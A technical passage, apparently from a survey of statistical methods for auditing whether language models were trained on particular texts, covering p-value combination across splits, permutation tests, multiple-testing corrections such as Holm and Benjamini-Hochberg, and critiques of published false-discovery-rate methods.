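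Maini and colleagues run ten splits and combine the p-values with the formula

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

In the first version of their paper, they call this an approximation. In the final version, they attribute it to the statistician Zbyněk Šidák and describe it as typically conservative. But Šidák's correction uses only the smallest p-value, and equals 1 − (1 − p_min)¹⁰. Replacing (1 − p_min)¹⁰ with the product of all ten 1 − p terms gives the probability that at least one of ten independent events with these probabilities occurs. This rule is much more demanding because all ten p-values have to be small.

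To see how demanding this is, suppose each of the ten p-values is valid. The combined value is at most 0.1 when the product is at least 0.9.

- If the ten splits were independent, this would happen with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The sum of the ten values −log(1 − pᵢ) would follow a gamma distribution with mean 10, and it would have to be below 0.105.
- If the ten p-values were identical, each would have to be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, so the false positive rate would be 0.0105.
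- Under any dependence whatever, the average of the ten p-values has to be at most 0.0105. An average of valid p-values is that small with probability at most twice 0.0105, or 0.021, for a reason explained below.

Real splits lie between the first two cases. With a correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed statistics, the false positive rate is below 0.002. If each single-split p-value is valid, a test with a nominal rate of 10% therefore has a real rate at least five times lower, and probably more than fifty times lower.

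This changes the meaning of "no false positives". Maini and colleagues report combined p-values of at least 0.98 for 19 of the 20 unused datasets, but these don't establish a wide margin, because ten splits with p-values of only 0.35 each would combine to 0.99. The exception was arXiv, at 0.58. For the formula to give 0.58, the ten p-values must have averaged no more than 0.083, so at least one split would have been a false positive on its own at the threshold of 0.1. One such result among 20 datasets is unsurprising from a valid test, but the formula made a borderline result look reassuring.

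The formula can also hide an invalid test. Suppose clustering makes the standard deviation of the t-statistic 1.41 times what it should be. At a threshold of 0.1, a single split would then wrongly flag 18% of unused corpora, but ten identical splits combined with this formula would flag only 5%. An auditor who saw the 5% rate would conclude that the test was conservative. Someone who later used a single split, or a better combining rule, would get far more false positives than expected.

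By the same reasoning, the false positives in the preprocessing comparison are worse than they look. If those figures also combine ten splits, a combined value of 0.05 means the p-values averaged about 0.005 on text the developer had not used. Valid p-values would average that low at most about 1% of the time, yet one variant's did so on two of the 20 datasets. Zhao and colleagues also combine p-values over several seeds, with what they call a Šidák correction. If they used the same formula with ten seeds, their four lowest results for unused text, between 0.06 and 0.09, correspond to averages below 0.01. A less conservative valid rule would then have put all four below their threshold of 0.05, making them false positives.

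How much power the formula loses depends on the strength of the signal. For most parts of the Pile, the combined p-value on training text was below 0.001, so the loss didn't matter. The loss matters more for a weaker signal, such as a shift of 0.1 standard deviations with 1,000 passages in each set. A single split detects this shift 83% of the time at a threshold of 0.1. With the formula, ten identical splits would detect it 47% of the time, and ten independent ones at most 16%, because all ten p-values would have to be below 0.1. The novelist's p-value of 0.013 from the opening example would become 0.12 if every split gave the same result, and the test would no longer flag her books.

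### Rules that allow for dependence

The simplest valid alternative is twice the average p-value. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, point out that the plain average is not necessarily a valid p-value. The factor of 2 follows from a property given in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). If P is an average of valid p-values, then for any v between 0 and 1,

average of max(v − P, 0) ≤ v²/2.

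A single uniform p-value satisfies this bound with equality, and averaging several never raises the left-hand side, however they depend on each other. Now set v = 2ε. Whenever P ≤ ε, max(2ε − P, 0) is at least ε, so ε · Pr(P ≤ ε) is at most (2ε)²/2 = 2ε². Dividing by ε gives Pr(P ≤ ε) ≤ 2ε.

The factor can't be smaller without further assumptions. Suppose that p₁ is uniform, and that p₂ equals 2ε − p₁ whenever p₁ is below 2ε and equals p₁ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their average is exactly ε with probability 2ε. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) proves that p-values from repeated random splits are exchangeable, but exchangeability alone doesn't allow a smaller factor, because p₁ and p₂ are also exchangeable in this example.

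Other averages are valid with different multipliers, which are e for the geometric mean and e × ln K for the harmonic mean of K p-values, or about 6.3 for ten splits. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) places these averages in one family that runs from the minimum to the maximum. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) uses ranks instead, multiplying the q-th smallest of U p-values by U/q. With ten splits and q = 5, the result is twice the fifth smallest p-value. The arbiter must fix q in advance, since trying every q and taking the smallest result requires an extra factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

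**The Cauchy combination.** Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, transform each p-value so that small ones become very large numbers, average the results and convert the average back:

T = average of tan[(0.5 − pᵢ)π], combined p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

When the p-values are independent, or all identical, T exactly follows a standard Cauchy distribution. Liu and Xie prove that, for other kinds of dependence, the formula becomes accurate as the threshold tends to zero if every pair of underlying test statistics is jointly normal. Their proof is for two-sided tests and doesn't guarantee the error rate at a threshold such as 0.05.

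That gap matters for dataset inference, which uses a one-sided test. *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (Ota, 2026) studies one-sided p-values whose test statistics all share the same positive correlation. When the significance level is fixed and the number of p-values grows, the usual cut-off is generally wrong. For a correlation of 0.5, the limit in Ota's theorem gives a false positive rate of roughly 9% at a nominal 5%. Ten splits would probably inflate the rate less. Ota proposes a corrected cut-off for weak correlations, but splits of one dataset are strongly correlated.

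*MATCH* (2026) compared rules for merging 20 p-values in simulations and found that all of them had false positive rates close to nominal and that the Cauchy combination had the most power. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) found that the Cauchy combination performed well on simulated microbiome data, but also constructed a case in which it failed to control false positives. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) reports that it becomes conservative when p-values are negatively correlated, because large positive and negative terms cancel.

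The rules can disagree completely about the same ten splits.

| The ten p-values | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | Twice the average | Ten times the smallest | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Nine of 0.001, one of 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One of 0.001, nine of 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nine of 0.001, one of 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

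The third row is the most informative for random splits of one dataset. Nine splits gave no evidence and one gave strong evidence, probably by luck. The Cauchy rule and the smallest p-value both flag the corpus because of that one split, but twice the average p-value doesn't. Twice the average is also valid under any dependence, so it is the better default for a dispute. An arbiter who wants a different rule should choose it before seeing any p-values.

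More refined methods can recover some of the power. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) estimates the dependence between splits from the data instead of assuming the worst case. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) shows how to keep adding splits until the result is stable while still controlling false positives. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) offers a version of the averaging rule with a randomly drawn cut-off, which is more powerful three times out of four. But a random cut-off would reintroduce the randomness that repeated splitting is supposed to remove.

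### A scoring rule fixed in advance

All these rules assume that each split gives a valid p-value, but leaks and preprocessing can make p-values invalid. Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the aggregator to entirely different documents. Their procedure uses three separate collections.

1. **The fitting collection** contains documents that the developer is known to have used and others that it is known not to have used. A logistic regression learns from their passages how to combine several membership scores into one number. The auditor then freezes the weights.
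2. **The base collection** contains only known non-members. The auditor compares each passage of a suspect document with the passages in this collection and gives it a rank p-value.
3. **The calibration collection** contains further known non-members. The auditor turns the passage p-values of every suspect and calibration document into one document score, by the same rule, and reports the rank p-value of the suspect's score among the calibration scores.

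The labels in the regression mean "used" and "unused", whereas in the pipeline of Maini and colleagues they mean "suspect" and "comparison". The regression is fitted without the suspect text, so it can't learn the peculiarities of the suspect's books. If it overfits the fitting collection, the document scores become less informative and the test loses power. But the rank p-value is valid for any frozen rule, as long as the suspect, if unused, is exchangeable with the calibration documents.

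Niu and colleagues compute the document score with the Cauchy transformation, but they estimate its null distribution from calibration documents. The theoretical Cauchy distribution doesn't apply because their passage p-values are dependent and they clip extreme values to keep the calculation stable. The transformation's sensitivity to a few small p-values is useful here because the model may have memorised only one passage, whereas a single extreme split is probably luck. In a paper of eight passages, one passage with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5 produce a score of about 40, where a typical score is near zero. Averaging 1 − p over the same passages would give 0.56 instead of 0.50, which is easy to miss. On arXiv papers, the Cauchy score detected about twice as many training documents as simple averaging at a false positive rate of 1%.

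The three collections must not overlap. Suppose an auditor fits a regression to 52 scores from 250 used and 250 unused passages, then calibrates on the same 250 unused passages. The regression has already lowered those passages' combined scores by fitting chance differences, so new unused passages score too high by comparison. Even if the 52 scores contain no information about training, about 12% of new unused passages would exceed the 5% cut-off.

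Data is scarce, and keeping the collections separate leaves less for each. Dividing BookTection's 60 non-member books equally among the three collections would leave 20 for calibration, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048. The fitting collection also needs documents that the developer trained on. Niu and colleagues suggest getting the labels from the developer, or using older Wikipedia articles and other public text that most developers train on. Weights learned from Wikipedia may work poorly on novels, but that would mainly reduce power.

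Freezing the rule doesn't solve distribution shift. BookTection's candidate members date from 2021 or earlier and its non-members from 2023, so a regression fitted to these labels may learn to recognise older books. If it does, and the calibration books are newer than the suspect books, the frozen rule will make a false accusation more likely.

### Shuffling labels through the whole pipeline

An arbiter who has no documents known to be in the training data can keep the original pipeline and estimate its null distribution by permutation. The arbiter repeatedly shuffles the labels "suspect" and "comparison" among whole books, each time rerunning every later step: normalisation, outlier treatment, regression, trimming, all ten splits and the rule that combines them. The p-value comes from the rank of the real labelling's result among the shuffled results.

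The arbiter must refit the aggregator for every shuffle. If the arbiter fits it once to the real labels and shuffles only the final scores, overfitting affects only the real result. When the whole pipeline runs each time, overfitting, leaks between halves and trimming errors affect the real and shuffled results alike. Even the formula 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) is then harmless, because it only ranks results.

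The computation is modest for dataset inference. A passage's membership scores don't depend on its label, so the arbiter queries the model only once. With 999 shuffles and ten splits, the remaining work is 10,000 small linear regressions. Post-hoc dataset inference would take far more computation, because each shuffle would require training new neural classifiers.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) audits a search for features of test questions that are associated with a language model's mistakes. The search compares each candidate feature with artificial decoys, then checks any discovery on held-out questions. To measure false findings, the researchers reran the full procedure 50,000 times, each time shuffling the errors within the discovery and held-out sets and generating new decoys. On one benchmark with 100 decoys, the search made at least one false discovery in 22.6% of shuffles,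 and one survived the held-out check in 8.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the figures were 9.8% and 3.7%. The held-out check removed most of the false findings, but the remaining rate depended on the number of decoys, which a reader might have taken for a technical detail.

The number of books limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. Three published and three unpublished books can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.05. With ten of each, there are 184,756 ways. The test is also valid only if the books are exchangeable when the developer used none of them, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the distribution of scores. Finished books and rough drafts aren't exchangeable, so comparing them would produce a small p-value even if the developer had trained on neither.

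## Correcting for many authors, publishers and documents

Suppose an authors' association tests 1,000 authors against one model. The developer trained on the work of 50 of them, and the test has a power of 40% at a threshold of 0.05. Even if every p-value is valid, the test will flag on average 20 of the 50 used authors and 47.5 of the 950 unused ones. About 70% of the flagged authors will be false positives, although the test's false positive rate is 5%, as intended.

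A much better test has the same problem if used corpora are rarer. Liu and colleagues imagine an auditor who screens a million texts, 1,000 of which the developer used, with a test that has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a power of 80%. The auditor flags 800 used texts and 999 unused ones, so 55.5% of the accusations are false.

### Two error rates for a whole screen

Let R be the number of corpora that a screen flags, and V the number of those that the developer did not use. Then

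family-wise error rate = probability that V is at least 1

false discovery rate = average of V/R, counting V/R as 0 when the screen flags nothing

In the association's screen, the family-wise error rate is almost 100% and the false discovery rate is about 70%. The false discovery rate can't exceed the family-wise error rate, because V/R is at most 1 and is 0 when V is 0. If the developer used none of the corpora, every accusation is false, so the two rates are equal.

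If an author sues after a screen of many authors flagged her, the screen needs to control the family-wise error rate. Among 1,000 authors whose books weren't used in training, the lowest p-value is about 0.001 on average, so chance alone can produce a result that would look strong for an author tested alone. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% limits the chance of any false accusation to 5%, whichever flagged author sues. An author who has her own books tested outside any screen doesn't need this correction.

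Controlling the false discovery rate is suitable when the results are leads for further inquiry. An association may use them to decide which publishers to ask for records, or whose books to try extracting word for word from the model, and it loses some time if one lead in ten is wrong.

It is less clear which rate suits a lawsuit over a long list of works. Liu and colleagues cite a complaint in which the film company Strike 3 Holdings accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 films, with potential damages of more than $350 million. If a list that long came from a screen with a false discovery rate of 10%, about 240 entries would be wrong. A family-wise guarantee would avoid this but would probably leave out most of the works the developer used.

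### Four corrections applied to one list

Suppose the association has p-values for ten authors. Six are in the table, and the other four are 0.19, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.87. Without a correction, a threshold of 0.05 flags all six authors in the table. The cut-offs are for an error rate of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
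| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate α by the number of tests m. Here the cut-off is 0.05/10 = 0.005, which flags two authors. If m₀ of the m corpora are unused, each has a chance of at most α/m of getting a p-value below the cut-off. The chance that any of them does is therefore at most m₀ × α/m, which is no more than α.

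Holm's procedure compares the lowest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its cut-off. It flags three authors here, because the third p-value, 0.006, is below 0.05/8 but the fourth, 0.021, is above 0.05/7. When the procedure first flags an unused corpus, all m₀ unused corpora are still on the list, so the cut-off is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of their p-values is that low is at most α, and so is the chance of any false positive. Holm's procedure never flags fewer corpora than Bonferroni and needs no further assumptions, so simplicity is the main reason to prefer Bonferroni.

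The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a level q. It finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most r × q/m, and flags every corpus up to that rank. In the table, it flags five authors because the fifth p-value meets its cut-off (0.024 against 0.025), even though the fourth misses its cut-off (0.021 against 0.020). A threshold of 0.024 would flag at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 unused authors on average, which gives an estimated false share of 4.8% among the five flagged.

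Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the p-values are independent or have a suitable kind of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests, which leaves only one author flagged, and 7.49 for 1,000 tests.

With the weak test from the opening example, correction removes nearly all the accusations, including the true ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a power of 40% at 0.05 means training shifts an author's score by 1.39 standard deviations. At the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00005, power falls to 0.6%, so the association would correctly identify about one author in every three screens. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would name at most one author in about seven screens out of ten.

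Suppose instead that training shifts the score by four standard deviations, which gives a power of 99% at a threshold of 0.05. If the arbiter knows the null distribution exactly, the average results are as follows.

| Correction | Used authors flagged, of 50 | Unused authors flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| None, threshold 0.05 | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 27 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli at 10% | 38 | 0.5 |
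| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 46 | 5 |

The 10% false discovery rate applies to the Benjamini-Hochberg list as a whole. Nearly all authors with very low p-values are listed correctly, but an author right at the cut-off has about a 66% chance of being listed wrongly. An association that cited the 10% rate when taking such an author's case to court would be misusing the figure.

### Too few calibration corpora to flag anything

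These corrections require very small p-values, but a rank p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1) with n calibration corpora. For 1,000 suspects, Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.00005, or 1/20,000, so the arbiter needs at least 19,999 calibration corpora to flag anyone. Holm's procedure starts from the same cut-off, so it requires just as many.

Benjamini-Hochberg can work with fewer calibration corpora if many suspects have low p-values. With 99 calibration corpora, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. When 1,000 suspects are tested at a level of 10%, the cut-off for rank r is r × 0.0001, which reaches 0.01 only at rank 100. The procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 suspects outscore every calibration corpus, or at least 200 have p-values of 0.02 or less, or at least 300 have p-values of 0.03 or less, and so on. In general, if m suspects are tested at level q with n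 calibration corpora, the number that must share the lowest possible p-value to be flagged at that value is m/[q(n + 1)], rounded up.

| Calibration corpora | Suspects, of 1,000, that must share the lowest p-value |
|---|---|
| 99 | 100 |
| 199 | 50 |
| 499 | 20 |
| 999 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 1 |

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with p-values estimated from a single sample of known nulls, and treats the size of that sample relative to the number of tests as a central question.

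In the association's screen the developer used only 50 authors, so with 99 calibration corpora even a perfect test would normally flag nobody. All 50 would get a p-value of 0.01, but on average only nine or ten unused suspects would get the same value, leaving the total well short of the 100 the procedure needs. In about 0.6% of screens, the calibration corpora all happen to score so low that 50 or more unused suspects score higher than all of them. The procedure then names at least 100 authors, and at least half of the names are wrong, because only 50 authors were used.

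The false discovery rate of this screen is about 0.3%, far below the 10% limit, because an empty list counts as zero. But at least half the entries in any non-empty list it produces are wrong. A reader who sees only such a list and the words "false discovery rate below 10%" would be badly misled, so the number of calibration corpora matters as much as the limit.

Testing fewer suspects helps as much as finding more calibration corpora. If the association limits the screen to 200 authors whose books were in a particular pirate library, only 20 of them need to share the lowest p-value. The association must choose the 200 without looking at their scores. Suppose it instead tests all 1,000 authors, keeps the 67 or so with p-values below 0.05, and then applies Bonferroni as though it had run only 67 tests. The cut-off becomes 0.00075, and the chance of at least one false accusation is about 50%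 instead of 5%.

### P-values that share a calibration set

When the arbiter ranks every suspect against the same calibration corpora, the p-values are not independent, because unusually low scores in those corpora lower every suspect's p-value. The correlation between the p-values of two unused suspects is only 1/(n + 2) for n calibration corpora, or about 0.01 when n is 99, but it makes the number of false accusations much more variable when many suspects are tested. With 950 unused authors and a threshold of 0.05, the mean number of false accusations is 47.5 whether or not the p-values are independent. The standard deviation would be about 7 with independent p-values, and is about 22 with a shared calibration set.

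Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate in this situation. One proof uses positive regression dependence on a subset, which roughly means that learning one unused corpus has a higher p-value never makes high p-values less likely for the rest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the procedure keeps its guarantee under this kind of dependence, and Bates and colleagues prove that rank p-values from a shared calibration set have this property. They also mention work that uses a martingale instead, which is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

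Assume there are no ties. Start with a cut-off below every score and raise it gradually. Let C be the number of calibration corpora still above the cut-off, V the number of unused suspects and R the number of all suspects. Benjamini-Hochberg amounts to stopping at the first point where

m(1 + C)/(n + 1) ≤ q × R

and flagging the R suspects that remain. Rearranging this gives a limit on the false share:

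V/R ≤ [q(n + 1)/m] × [V/(1 + C)]

At the start V = m₀ and C = n, so V/(1 + C) equals m₀/(n + 1). As the cut-off rises, corpora drop out one at a time. By exchangeability, the next to drop out among the unused suspects and calibration corpora is equally likely to be any of the V + C that remain. With probability V/(V + C) it is a suspect, and the ratio falls to (V − 1)/(1 + C). With probability C/(V + C) it is a calibration corpus, and the ratio rises to V/C. The average of the two outcomes is

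[V/(V + C)] × [(V − 1)/(1 + C)] + [C/(V + C)] × [V/C] = V/(1 + C),

which is the ratio before the drop. (Once no calibration corpora remain, the ratio can only fall.) The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and no rule for when to stop can raise its average above m₀/(n + 1). Putting this into the limit on V/R gives

false discovery rate ≤ q × m₀/m.

Niu and colleagues state that the proof requires all the unused suspects and calibration corpora to be exchangeable together, whatever the scores of the used corpora. This is a stronger condition than requiring each unused suspect to be exchangeable with the calibration corpora separately. If 30 suspects write for the same romance imprint and the calibration authors are unconnected, the scores of the 30 may rise and fall together in a way that the calibration scores don't. Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli are still valid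 then, because they require only that each p-value be valid on its own.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, as it does for a single rank p-value. An arbiter who has committed to one set may therefore prefer the adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues.

### Passages, books, authors and publishers

A corpus can be a book, an author's collected works or a publisher's whole list, each made up of smaller units. A correction controls the error rate only for the units that the arbiter tested and counted.

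Suppose a screen of books at a false discovery rate of 10% flags 100 books, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. The 90 are by 15 authors with six books each, and the 10 are by ten other authors. A list of authors based on these results would have 25 names, 10 of them wrong (40%). If the 15 used authors are with three publishers and the ten unused authors are with seven others, a list of publishers would have ten names, seven of them wrong (70%). The error rate tends to rise from books to authors to publishers because correct results tend to cluster, while false ones are more scattered. A developer that copied one of an author's books often copied the rest.

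An author-level test checks whether the developer used any of the author's work, so a positive result does not show that the developer used all of it. If an author has 20 books and the developer used one, flagging the author is correct, but claiming that the developer used all 20 would be wrong for 19 of them. This matters where damages are counted per work.

Splitting a screen into separate families also weakens the guarantee. Suppose 50 publishers each run Benjamini-Hochberg on their own authors at 10%, and the developer used nothing from 45 of them. Each of the 45 has up to a 10% chance of flagging someone, so about four or five could produce a list on which every name is wrong. If the other five correctly name two authors each, about a third of all the names would be false, even though every publisher kept to its own limit.

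The arbiter should therefore decide at which level to make accusations, compute one p-value for each unit at that level, and correct for all the units in the screen. A p-value for an author could come from Bonferroni over the author's books, but this loses weak evidence spread over many books. If an author has 20 books, each with a p-value of 0.03, the author's p-value is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. Niu and colleagues make the same objection to using Bonferroni for whole collections, where the signal is usually weak and spread over many documents. The arbiter can keep that evidence by computing a pooled score for each author and ranking it against pooled scores for calibration authors.

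### Paraphrases in place of a calibration set

Four recent methods try to control the false discovery rate when identifying individual training items. In *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare each suspect text with paraphrases of itself instead of using calibration texts. They call the paraphrases knockoffs, a statistical term for artificial copies that could be swapped with the originals without changing the joint distribution.

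1. A separate language model writes ten paraphrases of each text.
2. The auditor measures how strongly each version would change the model's weights in a further step of training, using the size of the gradient. A text that the model has already learned should produce a small gradient.
3. The statistic W is the average gradient size of the paraphrases minus that of the original. For an unused text, W should be equally likely to be above or below zero by any given amount.
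4. The auditor finds the smallest cut-off t for which (1 + number of texts with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and flags the texts with W ≥ t.

If 40 texts have W above 5 and 3 have W below −5, the estimated share of false positives at a cut-off of 5 is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. The number of texts with W below −5 is an estimate of how many unused texts have W above 5.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on part of each of three datasets and tried to identify the texts they had used. With a target of 10%, the achieved false discovery rates were:

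| Dataset | GPT-2 | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 19.7% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 23.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| BBC news | 10.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Seven of the nine rates are above the target. Two of those exceed it by only a tenth of a point, and four are about double it. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that the method effectively controls the rate on XSum and BBC news.

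Hu and colleagues blame imperfect paraphrases. If the model predicts an author's own wording more easily than a paraphraser's, W tends to be positive for unused texts too, and the number of negative values underestimates the number of false accusations. Nik Khah found the same bias when changing single words in novels. When Hu and colleagues selected unused texts so that W was more symmetric, the method kept much closer to its target. An auditor can't do this, because it requires knowing which texts are unused.

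The proof that W is symmetric also has a gap, because it treats the signs of the ten differences between original and paraphrase as independent when all ten involve the same original. Even if original and paraphrases came from one distribution, the difference between a single draw and the average of ten others would not be symmetric unless that distribution was symmetric too. With an exponential distribution, a single draw exceeds the average of a very large number of others only 37% of the time. However, averaging isn't the main cause of the excess, since a version with one paraphrase per text also exceeded the target in seven of the nine cases.

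Choosing a threshold on labelled data also failed to control the false discovery rate. For comparison, Hu and colleagues used 100 labelled texts to pick the threshold for the model's loss that gave the most power while keeping false positives to at most 10% of the texts flagged. On the test data, the false discovery rate exceeded 10% in all nine cases, ranging from 12.2% to 17.9%. Picking the most lenient threshold that meets the limit on a small sample favours thresholds that met it by luck.

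The knockoff method's power was above 80% in eight of the nine cases, but the models were trained on the fine-tuning texts three times, or ten times for GPT-2. The method also needs gradients, which an arbiter without access to the weights can't compute.

### Estimating how many texts were used

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q × m₀/m, where q is the nominal rate and m₀ of the m tested texts were not used in training. It is therefore stricter than necessary when the developer used many of the tested texts. If half were used, a nominal rate of 10% means an actual rate of at most 5%. Liu and colleagues' method, Provable Training Data Identification, estimates the proportion of used texts to try to recover the lost power.

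The method starts with ordinary rank p-values. Unused texts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used texts should rarely have p-values near 1. If 1,000 texts were all unused, about 100 would have p-values above 0.9. If only 60 do, roughly 60% of the texts are probably unused. The auditor multiplies every p-value by this share, so 0.04 becomes 0.024, and then runs Benjamini-Hochberg. The actual estimator is more refined and uses the density of p-values right at 1.

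On WikiMIA, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a target error rate of 5%, the method of Liu and colleagues achieved 4.9%, while the earlier knockoff method of Hu and colleagues reached 13.1%. Both used the same gradient statistic, so the difference came from how they set the threshold. Liu and colleagues ranked the statistic against texts known not to have been used in training, and did not need it to be symmetric around zero.

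The calibration data made this comparison much easier than a real audit. In each trial, Liu and colleagues split the benchmark randomly into halves and calibrated the test for one half on the unused texts in the other. The 398 calibration texts and the 398 unused test texts were therefore exchangeable, because they came from the same pool, with the same dates and sources. An arbiter who tests older novels but calibrates on recent ones has no assurance that the two sets are exchangeable.

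The method also guarantees a false discovery rate of at most q only in the limit, as the number of tested texts grows. With a short list, the auditor may overestimate the share of used texts and shrink the p-values too much. In a test with scientific papers of which 10% were training data, the estimate was typically off by 13 or 14 percentage points. An estimate of 24% instead of 10% would raise the bound on the false discovery rate from 5% to about 5.9%, a modest increase. For the association's screen, where 5% of the authors are used, a correct estimate would raise the cut-offs by only about 5%, so plain Benjamini-Hochberg, which has an exact guarantee, seems the better choice.

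Power was very low on ordinary pre-training data. Across three language models and three scores, with a target of 10%, the method found between 0.5% and 5.9% of the WikiMIA texts used in training, or about 2 to 27 of the 460 in each test. This was up to about four times as many as plain Benjamini-Hochberg found.

In a summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues present their method as an answer to the argument that membership inference can't prove a particular text was used. They reason that the method instead limits the share of false positives among the texts it flags. But this changes only which error rate the auditor controls. The p-values still come from texts known to be unused, so a difference in date or fame between those texts and the suspected ones would distort the whole list of flagged texts.

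### Calibration scores from a different model

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply rank p-values to image classifiers. They say their adjustment corrects for the dependence between p-values, but it is the standard Benjamini-Hochberg formula, which multiplies the p-value at rank r by m/r and then takes the lowest result at that rank or any later one.

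In one experiment, half of the tested images were unused and the target rate was 15%. The achieved rate was 14.5%, which Zhao, Qian and colleagues describe as close to the theoretical guarantee. But their theorem gives a stricter bound of 0.5 × 15% = 7.5% when half the images are unused, so the achieved rate was nearly twice that bound.

A likely reason is that the calibration scores came from a different model. In the version of the method the paper describes in full, the auditor trains surrogate models to imitate the target, then computes the calibration scores on the surrogates and the suspects' scores on the target. An unused image may score differently on the two, and then its score isn't exchangeable with the calibration scores. This failure was hidden in the experiment because the correct bound was only half the target rate. If nearly all the images had been unused, as in the association's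 screen, the same distortion could have pushed the rate well above 15%.

### Detecting a collection without being able to name its members

Niu and colleagues tested claims about whole collections and about individual papers on the same data, using arXiv papers and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. For each setting, they drew 1,000 collections of 30, 50 or 100 papers, with a known share of training papers in each. They used the energy test to check whether the collection as a whole differed from known unused papers, then applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to try to identify the training papers.

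When half of the papers were training data, the energy test detected about 75% of the collections of 30 papers and all of the collections of 100. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure identified fewer than 10% of the individual training papers in that case, and only 11% to 13% when every paper in the collection was training data. The false discovery rate stayed below 10% throughout.

The paper-level results explain the gap. At a threshold of 0.01, the test detects 15.6% of training papers. If a collection has 100 papers and half were used in training, about eight used papers and 0.5 unused papers would fall below that threshold on average. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would need ten papers below 0.01 to flag them. At a threshold of 0.05, the test detects 23% of training papers, so about 14 papers in total would fall below it, but the procedure would need 50.

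Shi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.68 for the best method in the OLMo-Detect benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, a p-value threshold of 0.01 then flags 4.8% of the documents used in training. In an archive where half the documents were used, 17% of those flagged would be false positives. Lowering that share to 10% requires a threshold of about 0.0004, which flags one used document in 280.

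Identifying individual training texts is more realistic after fine-tuning, when the model has seen each text several times. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned one Pythia model for ten passes over 10,000 synthetic documents. When half of a collection had been used, the energy test detected at least 96.7% of collections, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure identified less than a third of the used documents. On medical questions and answers, after two passes over about 90,000 records, the procedure identified around 75% of the used records.

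A calibration set dominated by long answers pushed the false discovery rate on these records above its 10% limit. The long answers also raised power, but this apparent gain came from p-values that were too low for both used and unused records. Varying the size of the calibration set from 1,000 to 10,000 records made little difference over much of that range, so a larger set would not have fixed the imbalance.

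In each setting, Niu and colleagues used the same calibration set throughout and redrew only the collections. Their error rates therefore don't measure how much the results would vary between calibration sets, and that variation is a large part of the uncertainty for an arbiter who has only one set.

A publisher could use the energy test to support a claim about its archive as a whole, even if it can't list the papers. If an association runs the test on many publishers' archives, it also needs to correct for the number of publishers. The proof for Benjamini-Hochberg covers rank p-values for single documents, not energy tests on several collections that share a calibration set. Holm's procedure is safe for these energy tests if each test is valid, and it is practical because the arbiter can lower the smallest possible p-value by shuffling more often. For 50 publishers and a family-wise error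 rate of 5%, the strictest cut-off is 0.001, which takes 999 shuffles for each publisher.

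## Repeated audits of successive models

To correct for multiple testing, an arbiter has to know how many tests were run, but some tests are not counted. An author may test her books on every new model a developer releases. An arbiter may keep adding passages until a positive result appears. Or many groups may run audits, and only those that find something publish.

### Tests that no screen counts

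If an arbiter tests twelve models for use of a corpus that none of them trained on, with a threshold of 0.05 for each test, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

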